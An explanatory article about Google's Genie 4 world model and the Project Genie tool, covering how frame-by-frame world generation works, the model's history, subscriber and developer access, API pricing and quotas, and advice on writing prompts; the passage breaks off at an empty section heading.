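# Genie 4 in Project Genie: Google's world generator for AI Ultra subscribers

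## World models, the Genie series and the January 2026 prototype

On 18 November 2026, Google opened Genie 4, its newest world model, to eligible subscribers of Google AI Ultra, the company's top AI subscription. They use it through Project Genie, a browser tool for creating interactive worlds and changing them while exploring them (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will look and change, including in response to a user's actions. Shlomi Fruchter leads the work on Genie with Jack Parker-Holder at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In an interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert*, shortly after Project Genie's launch in January 2026, he compared world models to language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model gains a working knowledge of language by training on one simple task, predicting the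 next word. A world model has a similarly simple task, predicting what happens next given what somebody in the scene has just done. At the time of the interview, the models predicted only what the scene would look like, though touch or smell would also count in principle.

The term "world model" is older than Genie. Parker-Holder credited a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing it, since they were the first to train a world model on visual input.

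### Video generators and game engines

A generated world can look like an ordinary AI video, but the user can control it as it is being generated. With a video generator such as Google's Veo, the user writes a description and gets a finished clip, which they can pause or rewind but can't move around inside. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the first model of the series, distinguishes the two by how finely a user can control them. A video model takes instructions for the video as a whole, while a world model takes them for each frame. A world model must therefore generate each frame before the user's next action is known. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes this as generally harder than producing a whole video, because small errors accumulate.

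A game engine, the software that runs a conventional video game, also responds at every frame, but it works from stored geometry and explicit rules. A wall has coordinates, a ball has a weight, and a routine written by a programmer calculates where the ball goes when a character kicks it. Genie has no stored geometry or routines of this kind. Fruchter gave the example of a ball on the floor of a generated room, which rolls when the user bumps into it even though no game engine is running in the background. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, wrote that world models predict how "space, time, gravity, and other physical forces" will evolve. That is a fair description of what appears on the screen, but the model learned from many examples of falling objects and contains no formula for gravity.

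NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, two well-known ways to make a navigable 3D scene without a full game engine, typically reconstruct a scene from photographs and store it as an explicit 3D representation. Parker-Holder and Fruchter granted that such scenes stay consistent as the viewer moves, but argued that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because the model creates them frame by frame from the description and the user's actions.

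Users cannot return to a Genie 4 world later, as they could to a level in a conventional game. Genie 4 still builds no lasting 3D assets, and nobody can re-enter a session (one continuous exploration) once it has ended, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Before Genie 4 arrived, Project Genie had a "revisit" option that ran the same prompts again, but Google warned on the tool's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, that the results could differ.

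### Generating a world frame by frame

The method behind all of this is frame-by-frame generation: the model produces each video frame from the preceding frames and the user's latest input. Engineers call it autoregressive generation, and TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) pointed out that large language models use the same mechanism, with words in place of frames. Bruce and colleagues set out the procedure for the first Genie, and the later models kept its basic loop:

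1. The user supplies a picture. A user who has only a text description can have an image generator turn it into a picture first.
2. The picture becomes the first frame. An encoder compresses it into tokens, a compact set of codes that is much cheaper to work with than raw pixels.
3. The user presses a key, say the one for "forward".
4. The model takes the tokens of the frames so far, together with the key press, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. A decoder turns these back into a picture, which appears on the screen.
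5. The new frame joins the history, and the process returns to step 3.

If *z* is a compressed frame and *a* is an action, the model predicts *z*ₜ₊₁ from *z*₁ … *z*ₜ and *a*₁ … *a*ₜ. Because the actions are part of the input, two people who start from the same first frame but press different keys get different worlds.

Generating frames fast enough for play is harder than generating a single frame. At 24 frames a second, the system has about 42 milliseconds per frame, and the history it must take into account keeps growing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave the example of a user who walks back to a spot after a minute away. To show the spot as it was, the model has to use frames from a minute earlier, about 1,440 frames back. It has to do this several times a second as new key presses come in.

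### Genie 1, 2 and 3

The first Genie, from February 2024, made two-dimensional worlds in the style of platform games, where a character runs and jumps across ledges. Its main contribution was a way around a shortage of training data. A model would ordinarily need recordings that pair video with the player's key presses to learn what each key does, but gameplay videos on the internet rarely include the key presses. Bruce and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 hours of these videos without any record of the keys.

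Bruce and colleagues had the system learn its own set of actions. During training, one component took the frames so far and the next frame, and encoded the change between them as one of eight codes. A second component then reconstructed the next frame using only the earlier frames and that code. Because eight codes can't capture a whole picture, training pushed each code to represent the changes that mattered most, such as a movement of the character. For play, the researchers removed the first component and let a person choose the code, a number from 0 to 7. The numbers had no labels, so a new player had to try each one to learn what it did, which the researchers likened to learning the buttons on a new controller. They found that a given number kept its meaning from one world to the next.

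The researchers also tested the model's invented action codes on CoinRun, a platform game that the model had almost certainly never encountered. They used the codes to label videos of expert play and trained an agent to imitate the experts. With as few as 200 labelled examples to translate codes into real buttons, the agent scored as well as one that had learned from the true key presses. This is good evidence that the codes have stable meanings, though CoinRun is similar to the games in the training videos.

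The first Genie was barely playable. It ran at about one frame a second and could take only 16 frames into account, or 1.6 seconds of video at the frame rate of its training clips. DeepMind did not release it.

Genie 2 followed on 4 December 2024 and moved the series to three dimensions. Each world started from a single image, and the player used an ordinary keyboard and mouse (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024, *Genie 2*). The model had to infer which part of the picture the keys should control, so that an arrow key moved the robot and not the trees or clouds. Worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the model could correctly redraw parts of a scene that had been out of view. Errors among the outtakes included a ghost appearing in a garden while the player stood still and a snowboarder doing parkour instead of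 snowboarding.

DeepMind built Genie 2 mainly to give AI agents an endless supply of environments to practice in, rather than for entertainment. DeepMind showed its game-playing agent SIMA following instructions such as "Open the blue door" inside a world that Genie 2 was generating.

The published Genie 2 clips came from the full model, which did not run in real time. Parker-Holder and colleagues said they could also play a distilled version (a faster model trained to imitate the full one) in real time, with worse pictures. That makes it slightly awkward that Parker-Holder and Fruchter introduced Genie 3, on 5 August 2025, as DeepMind's first world model to allow real-time interaction. The abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls it the first general world model to allow real-time interaction at 720p and a steady 24 frames a second, a narrower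 claim that is easier to defend.

Genie 3 built a world from a text prompt and kept it largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back about one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter described the consistency as emergent, meaning it came out of training without an explicit 3D model of the scene. Genie 3 also accepted live prompts, which Google then called "promptable world events". These are text instructions that a user types during a session, for example to change the weather or bring in a new character.

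The announcement acknowledged several limitations. Agents could perform only a narrow range of actions in the world, and simulating several independent characters in one scene was still a research problem. The model did not reproduce real places exactly, and text was often legible only if the user had included it in the description. Google gave access to a small group of academics and creators. Two days after the announcement, TechTalks doubted whether a model so expensive to run would find valuable uses soon.

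### Project Genie as it launched

*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced the tool's first release to the wider public on 29 January 2026. Access was limited to Google AI Ultra subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over, and excluded the business version of the plan. The announcement called the tool an experimental research prototype. It was a web app that combined Genie 3 with two other Google systems, the image generator Nano Banana Pro and the general-purpose model Gemini.

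A user began with what Google called world sketching. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the user described the environment in one text box and the character in another, and could also supply pictures. Nano Banana Pro turned these into a preview image. At this stage, the user could alter the image, choose a first-person or third-person view, and decide whether the character would walk, ride, fly or drive.

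The user then explored the world, and Genie 3 generated the path ahead as they moved. According to the help page as of October 2026, still before Genie 4, the W, A, S and D keys moved the character, the arrow keys turned the camera, and the spacebar made the character jump or rise. Google also recommended pressing the spacebar if a character started running backwards.

Users could also remix an existing world by building on its prompt. A gallery of selected worlds and a randomizer button offered starting points. At the end, users could download a video of the session, which was the only lasting record of the world.

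Every session stopped after 60 seconds. The limit came from the tool rather than the model, since DeepMind had announced Genie 3 with a few minutes of continuous interaction. SiliconANGLE took the difference as a hint that Google might lengthen sessions later, and Google did so for Genie 3 in November.

The more serious omission was promptable events, the ability to prompt a world while inside it. Rivas and colleagues wrote that "a few" of the abilities announced in August were not yet in the prototype, and named only this one. Users in January could therefore decide a great deal about a world before entering it, but once inside they could do little except move and look around. The prototype also generated no sound. Gangwar noted that Genie 4 is Google's first real-time world model to generate audio. Google warned that the prototype's worlds might stray from the prompt or from real-world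 physics, and that characters could be hard to steer or slow to respond.

In May, Google began letting users start from a real place in Street View, its street-level photography, but only at American locations. By October, it was offering Project Genie wherever it sells the Ultra plan.

### The release of Genie 4

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced the new model in *Genie 4* (2026) on 27 October 2026. It was then a research preview for trusted testers, whom Google had selected to use it before subscribers, as a Japanese news report, ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、リアルタイムで世界を生成・操作できるAIモデル「Genie 4」発表* (2026), confirmed. Google DeepMind wanted early feedback from testers before releasing the model more broadly, according to the model's product page, *Genie 4*.

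Genie 4 reached Ultra subscribers on 18 November, 22 days after its announcement, whereas Genie 3 had taken 177 days to reach the first of them. On 19 November, Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) announced that developers could also use the model through the Gemini API, the paid interface that lets outside programs call Google's models.

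## What the November 2026 release includes, who can use it and what it costs

Project Genie has offered two models since 18 November, when Google added Genie 4 and upgraded Genie 3. Google also introduced a community gallery and the Project Genie agent, a conversational assistant that helps users design a world and its soundtrack. らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news item, quotes Google DeepMind's copy of the announcement, in which the company promises "more responsive, social, and interactive world generation".

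According to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), Genie 4 introduced live prompts and sound that adapts to the scene. The older model, Genie 3, gained longer sessions, real-time events, the option of starting from a panorama, and world chaining, which links several worlds.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models offered | Genie 3 | Genie 3 and Genie 4 |
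| Live prompts | None | Text prompts in Genie 4, "real-time events" in Genie 3 |
| Sound | None | Native audio in Genie 4 |
| Project Genie agent | None; users filled in text boxes | Available |
| Gallery | Curated worlds | Community gallery |
| Panorama input | None | 360-degree panoramas in Genie 3 |
| World chaining | None | Available in Genie 3 |
| Session length | 60 seconds | Up to 3 minutes in Genie 3; 120 seconds in Genie 4 for developers |
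| Access | Ultra subscribers in the US, 18 or over | Eligible Ultra subscribers; waitlist for Google AI Pro |

Users need Genie 4 for sound and Genie 3 to start from a panorama. *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of Google DeepMind's post, gives a three-minute session limit for Genie 3 and no figure for Genie 4. 凤凰网科技 reported that developers can run Genie 4 for at most 120 seconds at a time. If that limit also applies in Project Genie, Genie 3 allows longer sessions.

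The "real-time events" in Genie 3 are probably the promptable events that Google left out of the January prototype. If so, subscribers got them in both models on the same day, nearly ten months after launch.

Reports differ on what the panorama feature does. 凤凰网科技 said it generates 360-degree panoramas, but overfeed.news and AlternativeTo described panorama "grounding", which means the user supplies a panorama and the model builds the world from it. The second description is more likely to be right because overfeed.news was summarizing Google DeepMind's own post.

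Genie 4 produces 720p video at 24 frames a second in the version developers receive, according to Kárník's *To musíte vyzkoušet* (2026). Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live* gave the same figures in May for the Genie 3 version. Google DeepMind claims the "highest-fidelity visuals" for the new model, but since the resolution is unchanged, any improvement must be in what the frames show.

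### Who counts as an eligible subscriber

Google opened Genie 4 to "eligible" Ultra subscribers, and the best guide to who is eligible is its earlier terms for Project Genie. As of October 2026, users had to be at least 18, have an Ultra membership and sign in with a personal Google Account. Project Genie was available wherever Google sold the Ultra plan. Google had excluded Ultra for Business in January, and the personal account requirement suggests that this exclusion still applied.

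It is less clear which price tier includes Project Genie. In January, PetaPixel's *Google Unleashes Project Genie, Letting Users Create Virtual Worlds From Still Photos* (2026) and Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds* put Ultra at $250 a month. In May, Google's *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* announced a gradual rollout to "all eligible Google AI Ultra $200 subscribers globally (18+)". Engadget's report on that rollout described it as covering all adult Ultra subscribers, but Google's wording is narrower. Google would have little reason to name the price if every Ultra subscriber paid the same, so it was probably selling Ultra at more than one price by then, with Project Genie included at the $200 level. Subscribers who pay a different amount may want to check that their plan includes Project Genie before counting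 on Genie 4.

The figure of $200 a month is the better basis for comparing costs because it is more recent and comes from Google. It is a US dollar price from May, and a subscriber's actual bill may differ.

らぼまる quotes Google as saying that Ultra subscribers could try the new version "starting today", while members of Google AI Pro, the cheaper plan below Ultra, could only join a waitlist on the Project Genie website.

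### Signing in and getting a turn

Project Genie is part of Google Labs, the company's site for experimental tools. The procedure in October, shortly before the update, was as follows:

1. The subscriber opens Project Genie and signs in with the personal account that holds the Ultra membership.
2. On the landing screen, they click "Create with Project Genie". People without access go to a Google Labs information page instead, though they can still look at other users' worlds in the gallery.
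3. If demand is high, they wait in a queue and watch the page for their turn.
4. When the turn comes, they have 30 seconds to create the world.

Thirty seconds is a short time to invent a landscape and a character, so it makes sense to write the description while waiting. Google advised subscribers who met the conditions but still couldn't get in to check that they had signed in with the right account, then contact support for Google One, its subscription service.

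Exploring worlds did not use AI credits, which subscribers spend on some of Google's other generation tools. Google said this was because the tool was still an early research prototype. Its help page set no daily limit on the number of worlds, but the queue, the session timer and server load limited use in practice. A generation could fail when too many people were generating worlds at once, and heavy load could also lower the quality of the video stream.

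These terms date from when Project Genie ran only Genie 3, and Google may have changed them with the update. The exemption from credits is especially open to change because it depended on the tool's experimental status. The tool was still experimental in November, when Google DeepMind described both models as belonging to "the frontier research space", according to overfeed.news.

Hardware explains much of this rationing. According to Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*, Google originally limited sessions to 60 seconds because each one uses a dedicated chip, and short sessions let more people try the prototype. Google tripled the limit for Genie 3, so each chip might serve only a third as many people. Ignoring loading time, that means 20 sessions an hour instead of 60. Google would then need more chips or a more efficient model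 to keep the queue from growing. This may also be why Pro members have a waitlist.

### Access for developers

The other way to reach Genie 4 is through the Gemini API, where Google opened the model to developers on 19 November. Developers connect through the Interactions API, the part of the service for multi-turn exchanges. They can also try the model in Google AI Studio, a browser-based workspace for testing Google's models, which now has an interactive canvas and some starter apps. A world can begin from text, a reference image or both.

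Google suggests using Genie 4 mainly to prototype interactive experiences, visualize spaces, and train robots and AI agents. 凤凰网科技 listed several restrictions. The picture is always 16:9 landscape, which rules out a full-screen portrait app for phones, and developers can't set the frame rate. The model can't take live audio or video as input or search the web. It runs only in US data centers, so users far from them have a longer control delay.

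The agent and the community gallery are features of Project Genie. A developer who wants something similar has to build it.

### What a minute of Genie 4 costs

Google bills developers by the token, for text as well as video. 凤凰网科技 gave three rates from Google's official price list:

- $1.50 per million tokens for text and reference images that the developer sends in
- $9 per million tokens for text that the model returns
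- $17.50 per million tokens for video, including stereo sound

Each frame of video counts as 240 tokens, and the model produces 24 frames a second. The cost of a session follows from these figures:

- 240 tokens × 24 frames = 5,760 tokens a second
- 5,760 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.1008, or about $0.10 a second
- $0.1008 × 60 = $6.048, or about $6.05 a minute
- $0.1008 × 120 = $12.096, or about $12.10 for a session of the maximum length

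Almost the whole bill is for video. A long description of 1,000 tokens costs $0.0015 to send, while a single frame costs $0.0042. The video charge depends only on how long the session runs, since the model produces 24 frames a second whether the user is fighting or standing still.

An hour at this rate costs about $363, which is far too much for conventional games, since people play them for dozens of hours. But an architect may accept paying $9.07 to walk a client through a proposed lobby for a minute and a half.

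### The subscription and the developer price

An Ultra subscription costs $200 a month, which would buy 33 minutes of Genie 4 at the developer price, or about 16 sessions of the maximum length. January's subscription price of $250 would buy 41 minutes. A subscriber who uses Genie 4 for a little over a minute a day would therefore get $200 worth of use a month from Genie 4 alone.

The API is cheaper for somebody who only wants to try the model. One full session costs $12.10, while a month of Ultra costs $200. A Pro member on the waitlist might also consider the API, although it requires a paid developer account and doesn't include the agent or the gallery.

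Neither price is a measure of what Genie 4 costs Google to run. Subscribers pay a flat fee for a bundle of services, whether they use Project Genie every evening or never open it. Three hours of exploration in a month would cost $1,089 at the developer price. Google could lose money on a subscriber who explores that much if its actual running costs are high enough, but whether it loses money on the plan also depends on how many subscribers do the same.

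The developer price applies to Genie 4 alone, but it may not be better evidence, because Google seems to have applied an existing video price to its world model. eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* found the same three rates on two of Google's price pages for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, a video generator that returns finished clips. Google put that model's video at approximately $0.10 a second at 720p, which implies about 5,700 tokens a second, almost the same as Genie 4's 5,760.

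A video generator can wait until a chip is free and deliver the clip when it is ready. A world model has to deliver every frame on time, and Google said in January that each Genie 3 session kept a chip to itself. If Genie 4 works the same way, cost-based prices per second would probably differ between the two kinds of model. Google DeepMind says on its product page that Genie 4 builds on capabilities from the Gemini family, including Gemini Omni, which is some reason to expect similar costs. But even then, a list price includes a profit or loss of unknown size. Google could be selling below cost to attract developers, or charging extra for a product with few rivals.

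Google had already cut the price of ordinary video generation before Genie 4 reached developers. gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026) reported on 5 November that Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 a second at 720p, 30 percent less than its predecessor. Genie 4 costs 44 percent more per second than Omni 1.2 Flash, but Omni clips stop at 15 seconds and users can't steer them.

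### Developer quotas and the billing warning

Genie 4 has no free tier. Citing Unite.AI's account of a Google guide, 凤凰网科技 gave the limits for three paid tiers. If every request opens one session and every session runs for the full 120 seconds, the daily quotas correspond to the following amounts of video:

| Paid tier | Sessions at once | Requests a day | Most video a day | Cost of that video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
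| Tier 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 minutes | $605 |
| Tier 2 | 5 | 250 | 500 minutes | $3,024 |
| Tier 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 minutes | $12,096 |

The limit on simultaneous sessions matters most for a public app. Even Tier 3 allows only ten, so an eleventh visitor has to wait until one of those sessions ends.

The price and the quota are both obstacles to training AI agents, which was DeepMind's main reason for building Genie 2. The video for a thousand hours of practice would cost about $363,000 and, at Tier 3's maximum of roughly 33 hours a day, would take 30 days to generate. Researchers inside Google don't have to pay the list price, but an outside laboratory would probably use Genie 4 to test agents in a modest number of unusual worlds and do most of its training in a conventional simulator.

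Developers must also have their program end each session by calling `complete()` or `cancel()`. If the web page closes or the connection drops before that call, the model does not immediately stop generating video, and Google does not immediately stop charging for it.

If a visitor leaves an app after 20 seconds, the developer pays $2.02 if the session ends then, but $12.10 if it runs to the 120-second limit. For 1,000 such visitors, Tier 3's daily maximum, the difference is about $10,000. A page that the visitor has closed may never send the command to end the session, so it is safer for the developer's own server to detect the lost connection and send the command.

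## Creating a world from text, images or a conversation

A Project Genie user can write a description, upload a picture, or talk an idea through with the new Project Genie agent.

### The steps before exploration

Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie* is the current guide for Genie 4. Google's help page gives the steps in more detail but predates Genie 4, so some buttons may have changed since. Together they suggest this order:

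1. Choose a model. Genie 4 has sound, while Genie 3 accepts panoramas and allows sessions of up to three minutes.
2. Describe the environment and the character. In October, each had its own text field. Users short of ideas could click "Roll the dice" for a surprise world, or pick an American location in Street View and a visual style for it.
3. Upload a reference image, if there is one.
4. Choose a viewpoint. In first person, the user looks through the character's eyes. In third person, the character is visible on the screen.
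5. Check the preview image, and add, change or remove anything that looks wrong.
6. Click "Next" and stay on the page. Generation takes a few moments, and then exploration starts automatically.

In October, users chose the viewpoint with a button, but the Genie 4 guide tells them to write it into the prompt. Doing both is sensible if the button is still there. DeepMind's prompt for a dragon ride mentions the first-person view in every paragraph except the last, which is about sound. Its exclusions include drone cameras, over-the-shoulder shots and any view of the rider's face.

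Project Genie makes a preview for text prompts, and the preview influences how the finished world looks. If it shows two boats where the user wanted one, the session will probably begin with two boats. The user could try to remove the extra boat later with a live prompt, but that takes up session time. It may also make the world less stable, since drift becomes more noticeable after several complex edits, according to Google DeepMind's product page. The preview is a still image, so the user has to enter the world to check how the character moves and what the world sounds like.

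Developers who use the API can create the reference image in an image generator. This is worth doing because ten seconds in a badly framed world costs about $1.

### "Environment" and "Character"

The product page shows 18 different prompts, five of which have two parts labelled "Environment" and "Character". The other 13 aren't divided this way, so Genie 4 evidently doesn't need the labels. They are still useful for planning a world, and they match the two text fields in Project Genie.

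The Environment part describes the place, including its terrain, objects, light, weather and visual style. The Character part describes what the user controls or looks out from. It can also set how the character moves, what it can do and where the camera is.

A character can be an object as well as a person or an animal. In January, according to 9to5Google, users were asked whether theirs was "a person, animal, object, or something else". DeepMind's characters for Genie 4 include a watermelon on a stone plinth and a long stream of pink satin winding through a meadow. In a prompt about a balloon flight over Antarctica, the Character part describes only the view from inside the basket.

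Google Labs showed the most detailed example of the division, an older one, on Project Genie's page in June. The Environment part describes a workbench scattered with a toy car, an ice cream cone, a puzzle and some alphabet blocks. The Character part describes a cardboard box with two fat legs. The box walks heavily, jumps straight up and shoves the other objects by head-butting them, and the camera follows it closely.

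The Environment part also specifies that the objects on the bench are "distinct from the player character", probably because the model has to identify what the keys control. Genie 2 similarly had to move the robot and not the trees. Moving the wrong thing is an easier mistake to make when the bench is full of small objects, especially if the character is also small.

Some phrases in the Character part describe effects that a prompt can't fully produce. For example, Google Labs gave a shiba inu "highly responsive controls". This phrase may lead the model to generate quick turns, but it can't shorten the time it takes for a key press to reach Google's servers and for the resulting picture to come back.

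### Three of DeepMind's prompts

DeepMind published these prompts without explaining their wording, so the reasons suggested here are inferences from the text and from DeepMind's list of the model's limitations.

**The pond.** The Environment part describes a dark pond seen from directly above, with lily pads and pink water lilies crowded around the open water. The Character part places a small, empty wooden rowboat with three bench seats diagonally in the middle, and the description ends with "The boat is still."

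Leaving the rowboat empty means that the model doesn't have to draw a rower, and there is no question of whether the keys move the rower or the boat. Keeping the boat still may help in a similar way, because any movement after the session begins is then more likely to be a response to the user. The view from above leaves out the horizon and the far bank, so the model has less scenery to keep consistent. The user can also count the three seats later to check whether the boat has changed.

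The prompt for the stained-glass landscape is about 250 words long, and most of it is about the glass. It lists a river, fields, flowers, trees, mountains and a sun, and describes how most of them should look in glass. Everything must "remain made of stained glass or crystal at all times". The prompt rules out real grass, real water and a normal sky, and twice rules out realism outside the stained-glass universe.

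The repetition is probably meant to prevent drift. Glass grass is rarer than ordinary grass, so a model that generates each frame from earlier ones could gradually switch to ordinary grass as the user moves into new parts of the landscape. The preview shows only the beginning, so it can't reveal this problem.

The stained-glass prompt also includes "no text", which may be meant to avoid garbled lettering. DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 often produces legible text only when the wording is in the world description. This prompt is weak evidence for that explanation, because a meadow has few signs anyway. Another DeepMind prompt, for an illustrated city street, is stronger evidence because it bans store signs, billboards, posters, labels and all other visible lettering, which would normally fill a shopping street.

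The prompt for the Japanese station describes a crowded rural station in the 1980s, with a railway inspector near the camera and a long red train on the nearest track. It specifies the train's position four times in different words, ending with "no distant train". It also mentions the crowd several times and excludes empty platforms and sparse crowds.

These prohibitions seem to correct earlier attempts in which the train was too far away and the platform too empty. A dense crowd is difficult to generate, and DeepMind lists interactions among several independent characters as an open research problem. The prompt makes this easier by having the passengers stand, walk, board and wait, which requires little interaction.

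The station prompt doesn't include any text for name boards or timetables, so these will probably be illegible if DeepMind's warning applies here. A user who wants a readable name board can put the station's name in the description.

Other prompts on the page suggest more weaknesses. One for a river scene specifies exactly two axolotls, repeats the number near the end and finishes with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!", probably because the model had generated an axolotl with too many legs. Several prompts also include instructions to avoid a computer-generated or video-game look, which suggests that Genie 4 may still produce a game-like style when the prompt aims for photographic realism. By contrast, in October Google advised Genie 3 users to try a more game-like version of a realistic scene if they had trouble controlling a character in it.

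### Writing a prompt

The guide recommends short declarative sentences and strong sensory details, such as rain on cobblestones, which can affect both the picture and the sound. DeepMind's examples vary widely in length. One uses 19 words to describe a crowned crane walking across snow. A long prompt can still use short sentences, but each extra requirement is another thing the model can get wrong.

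This example for Genie 4 has about 50 words:

> **Environment:** It is a foggy morning in a small fishing harbor. Three blue boats lie at the quay. The cobblestones are wet. Any signs are blank.<br>
> **Character:** A ginger cat walks slowly and jumps onto low walls. It is seen in third person from behind, centered in the frame.<br>
> **Audio:** Gulls call and water slaps against the boats. There is no music.

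| Clause | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A small fishing harbor on a foggy morning | Sets the place, light and weather; the fog also hides distant scenery that could drift |
| Three blue boats lie at the quay | Gives a number and a color to check in the preview and again during the session |
| The cobblestones are wet | Affects the reflections and the sound of the surface |
| Any signs are blank | Avoids garbled lettering by describing what to show in its place |
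| A ginger cat | Identifies what the keys control, with no other animal on the ground to confuse it with |
| Third-person view from behind, centered in the frame | Sets the camera and leaves room to move |
| It walks slowly and jumps onto low walls | Describes the movements the user will want from the keys |
| Gulls, water slapping against the boats, no music | Guides the native audio, and would be pointless in Genie 3 |

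The prompt doesn't describe what happens next. The user can make the fog lift or a fisherman appear later with a live prompt.

In *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, McHugh-Johnson (2026) recommended similarly simple descriptions for Genie 3, such as an underwater scene with lots of coral and a goldfish as the character. McHugh-Johnson also suggested giving the character an effect on its surroundings, such as a puff of smoke each time it hops forward.

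### Starting from a picture

Parker-Holder told Google's *Ask a Techspert* that the best way to begin is with one or more images and some text. His team often made the images with Nano Banana. Text alone also works, but he found it less entertaining.

A picture can show details that are tedious to describe, such as the exact curve of a street or the pattern on a coat. The user can then use the text to describe what should move, what should stay the same and how the world should sound. DeepMind did this with a picture of a saxophonist on a floating platform. Its prompt specifies the picture as "the exact first frame" and lists what to preserve, including the concrete edges, the small twisted tree and the man's loose brown suit. It also describes what a still picture can't show, such as his breathing, the movement of his fingers and the sound of the lake.

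The guide recommends a clear, well-lit, high-quality image. For a third-person world, the subject should be in the center with space around it, and McHugh-Johnson added that enough of the background should be visible to define the environment. A close-up portrait is a poor choice because the model would have to generate nearly everything around the face. A horizontal photo will also probably work better than a vertical one, at least for developers, since the developer version of Genie 4 produces only 16:9 video, according to 凤凰网科技.

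Google warned Genie 3 users that a world might not look like the image they supplied, and DeepMind says Genie 4 still can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Someone who uploads a photo of their kitchen can expect a similar kitchen, perhaps with a door or window that the real one doesn't have.

### Panoramas in Genie 3

A 360-degree panorama leaves the model less to invent. An ordinary photo might cover 70 degrees of a room, so the model has to make up the other 290 when the user turns around. A panorama records the view in every direction from one point, so it already shows what is behind the camera.

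The advantage should be greatest when the user stays near that point. A panorama doesn't show what is behind the sofa or around the corner, so the model has to invent those parts when the user walks there. The room may also drift from the original view as the session goes on. When Genie 3 was announced, its visual memory was much shorter than a three-minute session. The model is more likely to restore the room correctly after the user spends two minutes in the hallway if it can use the panorama throughout the session rather than only at the beginning.

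A user who wants to explore their own living room has to choose between Genie 3's more complete starting point and Genie 4's native audio.

### The Project Genie agent

Users can describe a world to the agent in ordinary conversation instead of filling in the two parts of a prompt. The agent helps turn the description into opening visuals, a soundtrack and rules for the world. For example, a user might ask for a haunted library that won't frighten a six-year-old, and the agent might suggest a friendly ghost, warm lamps and creaking shelves.

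The agent probably relies on the same kinds of models that Rivas and colleagues named in January. A natural division would have Gemini handle the conversation, an image generator make the opening picture, and Genie generate the world. The soundtrack could be separate music or a description that Genie 4 follows when it generates its native audio.

Because Genie has no programmed routines, a rule such as "the door opens after ten coins" is more like an instruction that the model may or may not follow. Rules with an immediate visible effect, like the cardboard box's head-butt, should be easier for Genie to follow than rules that require an exact count over two minutes. DeepMind says Gemini helps Genie 4 interpret prompts and plan events. This may make longer rules more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that Genie will follow them.

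### When to write the prompt directly

The agent is most useful to someone who has a vague idea or hasn't thought about viewpoint or sound. Direct prompting is better for a user who already knows what the first frame should look like, particularly if they have a picture of it, because details could change when they describe the picture to the agent.

Writing the description directly also makes it easier to find out what went wrong in a world. If the harbor cat keeps walking into the water, the user can change only the sentence about its movement and try again. An agent that rewrites the whole description might fix the cat but also change the boats.

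The 30-second limit on creating a world, if it still applies, may be another reason, because it leaves time to paste in a finished prompt but hardly enough for a conversation.

DeepMind's guide also suggests asking the Gemini app to rewrite or expand a description, and McHugh-Johnson gave the same advice in March, before the agent existed. The user can then cut anything unnecessary that Gemini added and paste in the rest. Developers, who don't have the agent, can do this too.

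Direct prompting doesn't require much writing skill. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (Bellan, 2026) is a TechCrunch reporter's account of using the January prototype. One of DeepMind's own Genie 4 prompts specifies only the setting, the Royal Opera House just after a show, and the character, "A member of the audience."

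## Changing a world while exploring it, and how the model does it

Once a world opens, the user can move the character and the camera with the keyboard and mouse, or change the world by typing live prompts.

The W, A, S and D keys move the character, and the mouse turns the camera. If the mouse does nothing, the arrow keys might turn the camera, as they did in Genie 3.

Live prompts let users make changes that the keys can't. Google DeepMind's examples include landscapes, events, new characters, weather, sound and camera angles. The mouse is quicker for looking left, but switching to a bird's-eye view probably needs a prompt.

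DeepMind recommends keeping live prompts simple. In the harbor world from the previous section, a user might type "The fog lifts" or "A fisherman walks along the quay", and later redirect him with "The fisherman turns back and unties a boat." Asking for one change at a time is safer, because if the fog lifts but no fisherman appears, the user knows which prompt to try again.

Typing a prompt also uses up session time, since the world presumably keeps running. At 40 words a minute, a 12-word prompt takes 18 seconds, which is 15 percent of a developer's two-minute maximum and costs about $1.81. Pasting in prompts written beforehand saves most of that time and money.

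When DeepMind introduced live prompts with Genie 3, it demonstrated them by adding deer to a ski run, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. The abstract of the Genie 3 talk at NeurIPS also proposed using them to "model counterfactuals", which means changing something in a scene to see what difference it makes.

In Genie 4, a Gemini model can now turn one instruction into a sequence of events. This is a bigger advance than changing the weather or adding people and objects, much of which Genie 3 could already do. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), listed those changes among Genie 4's advances.

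### Three commands at a tea table

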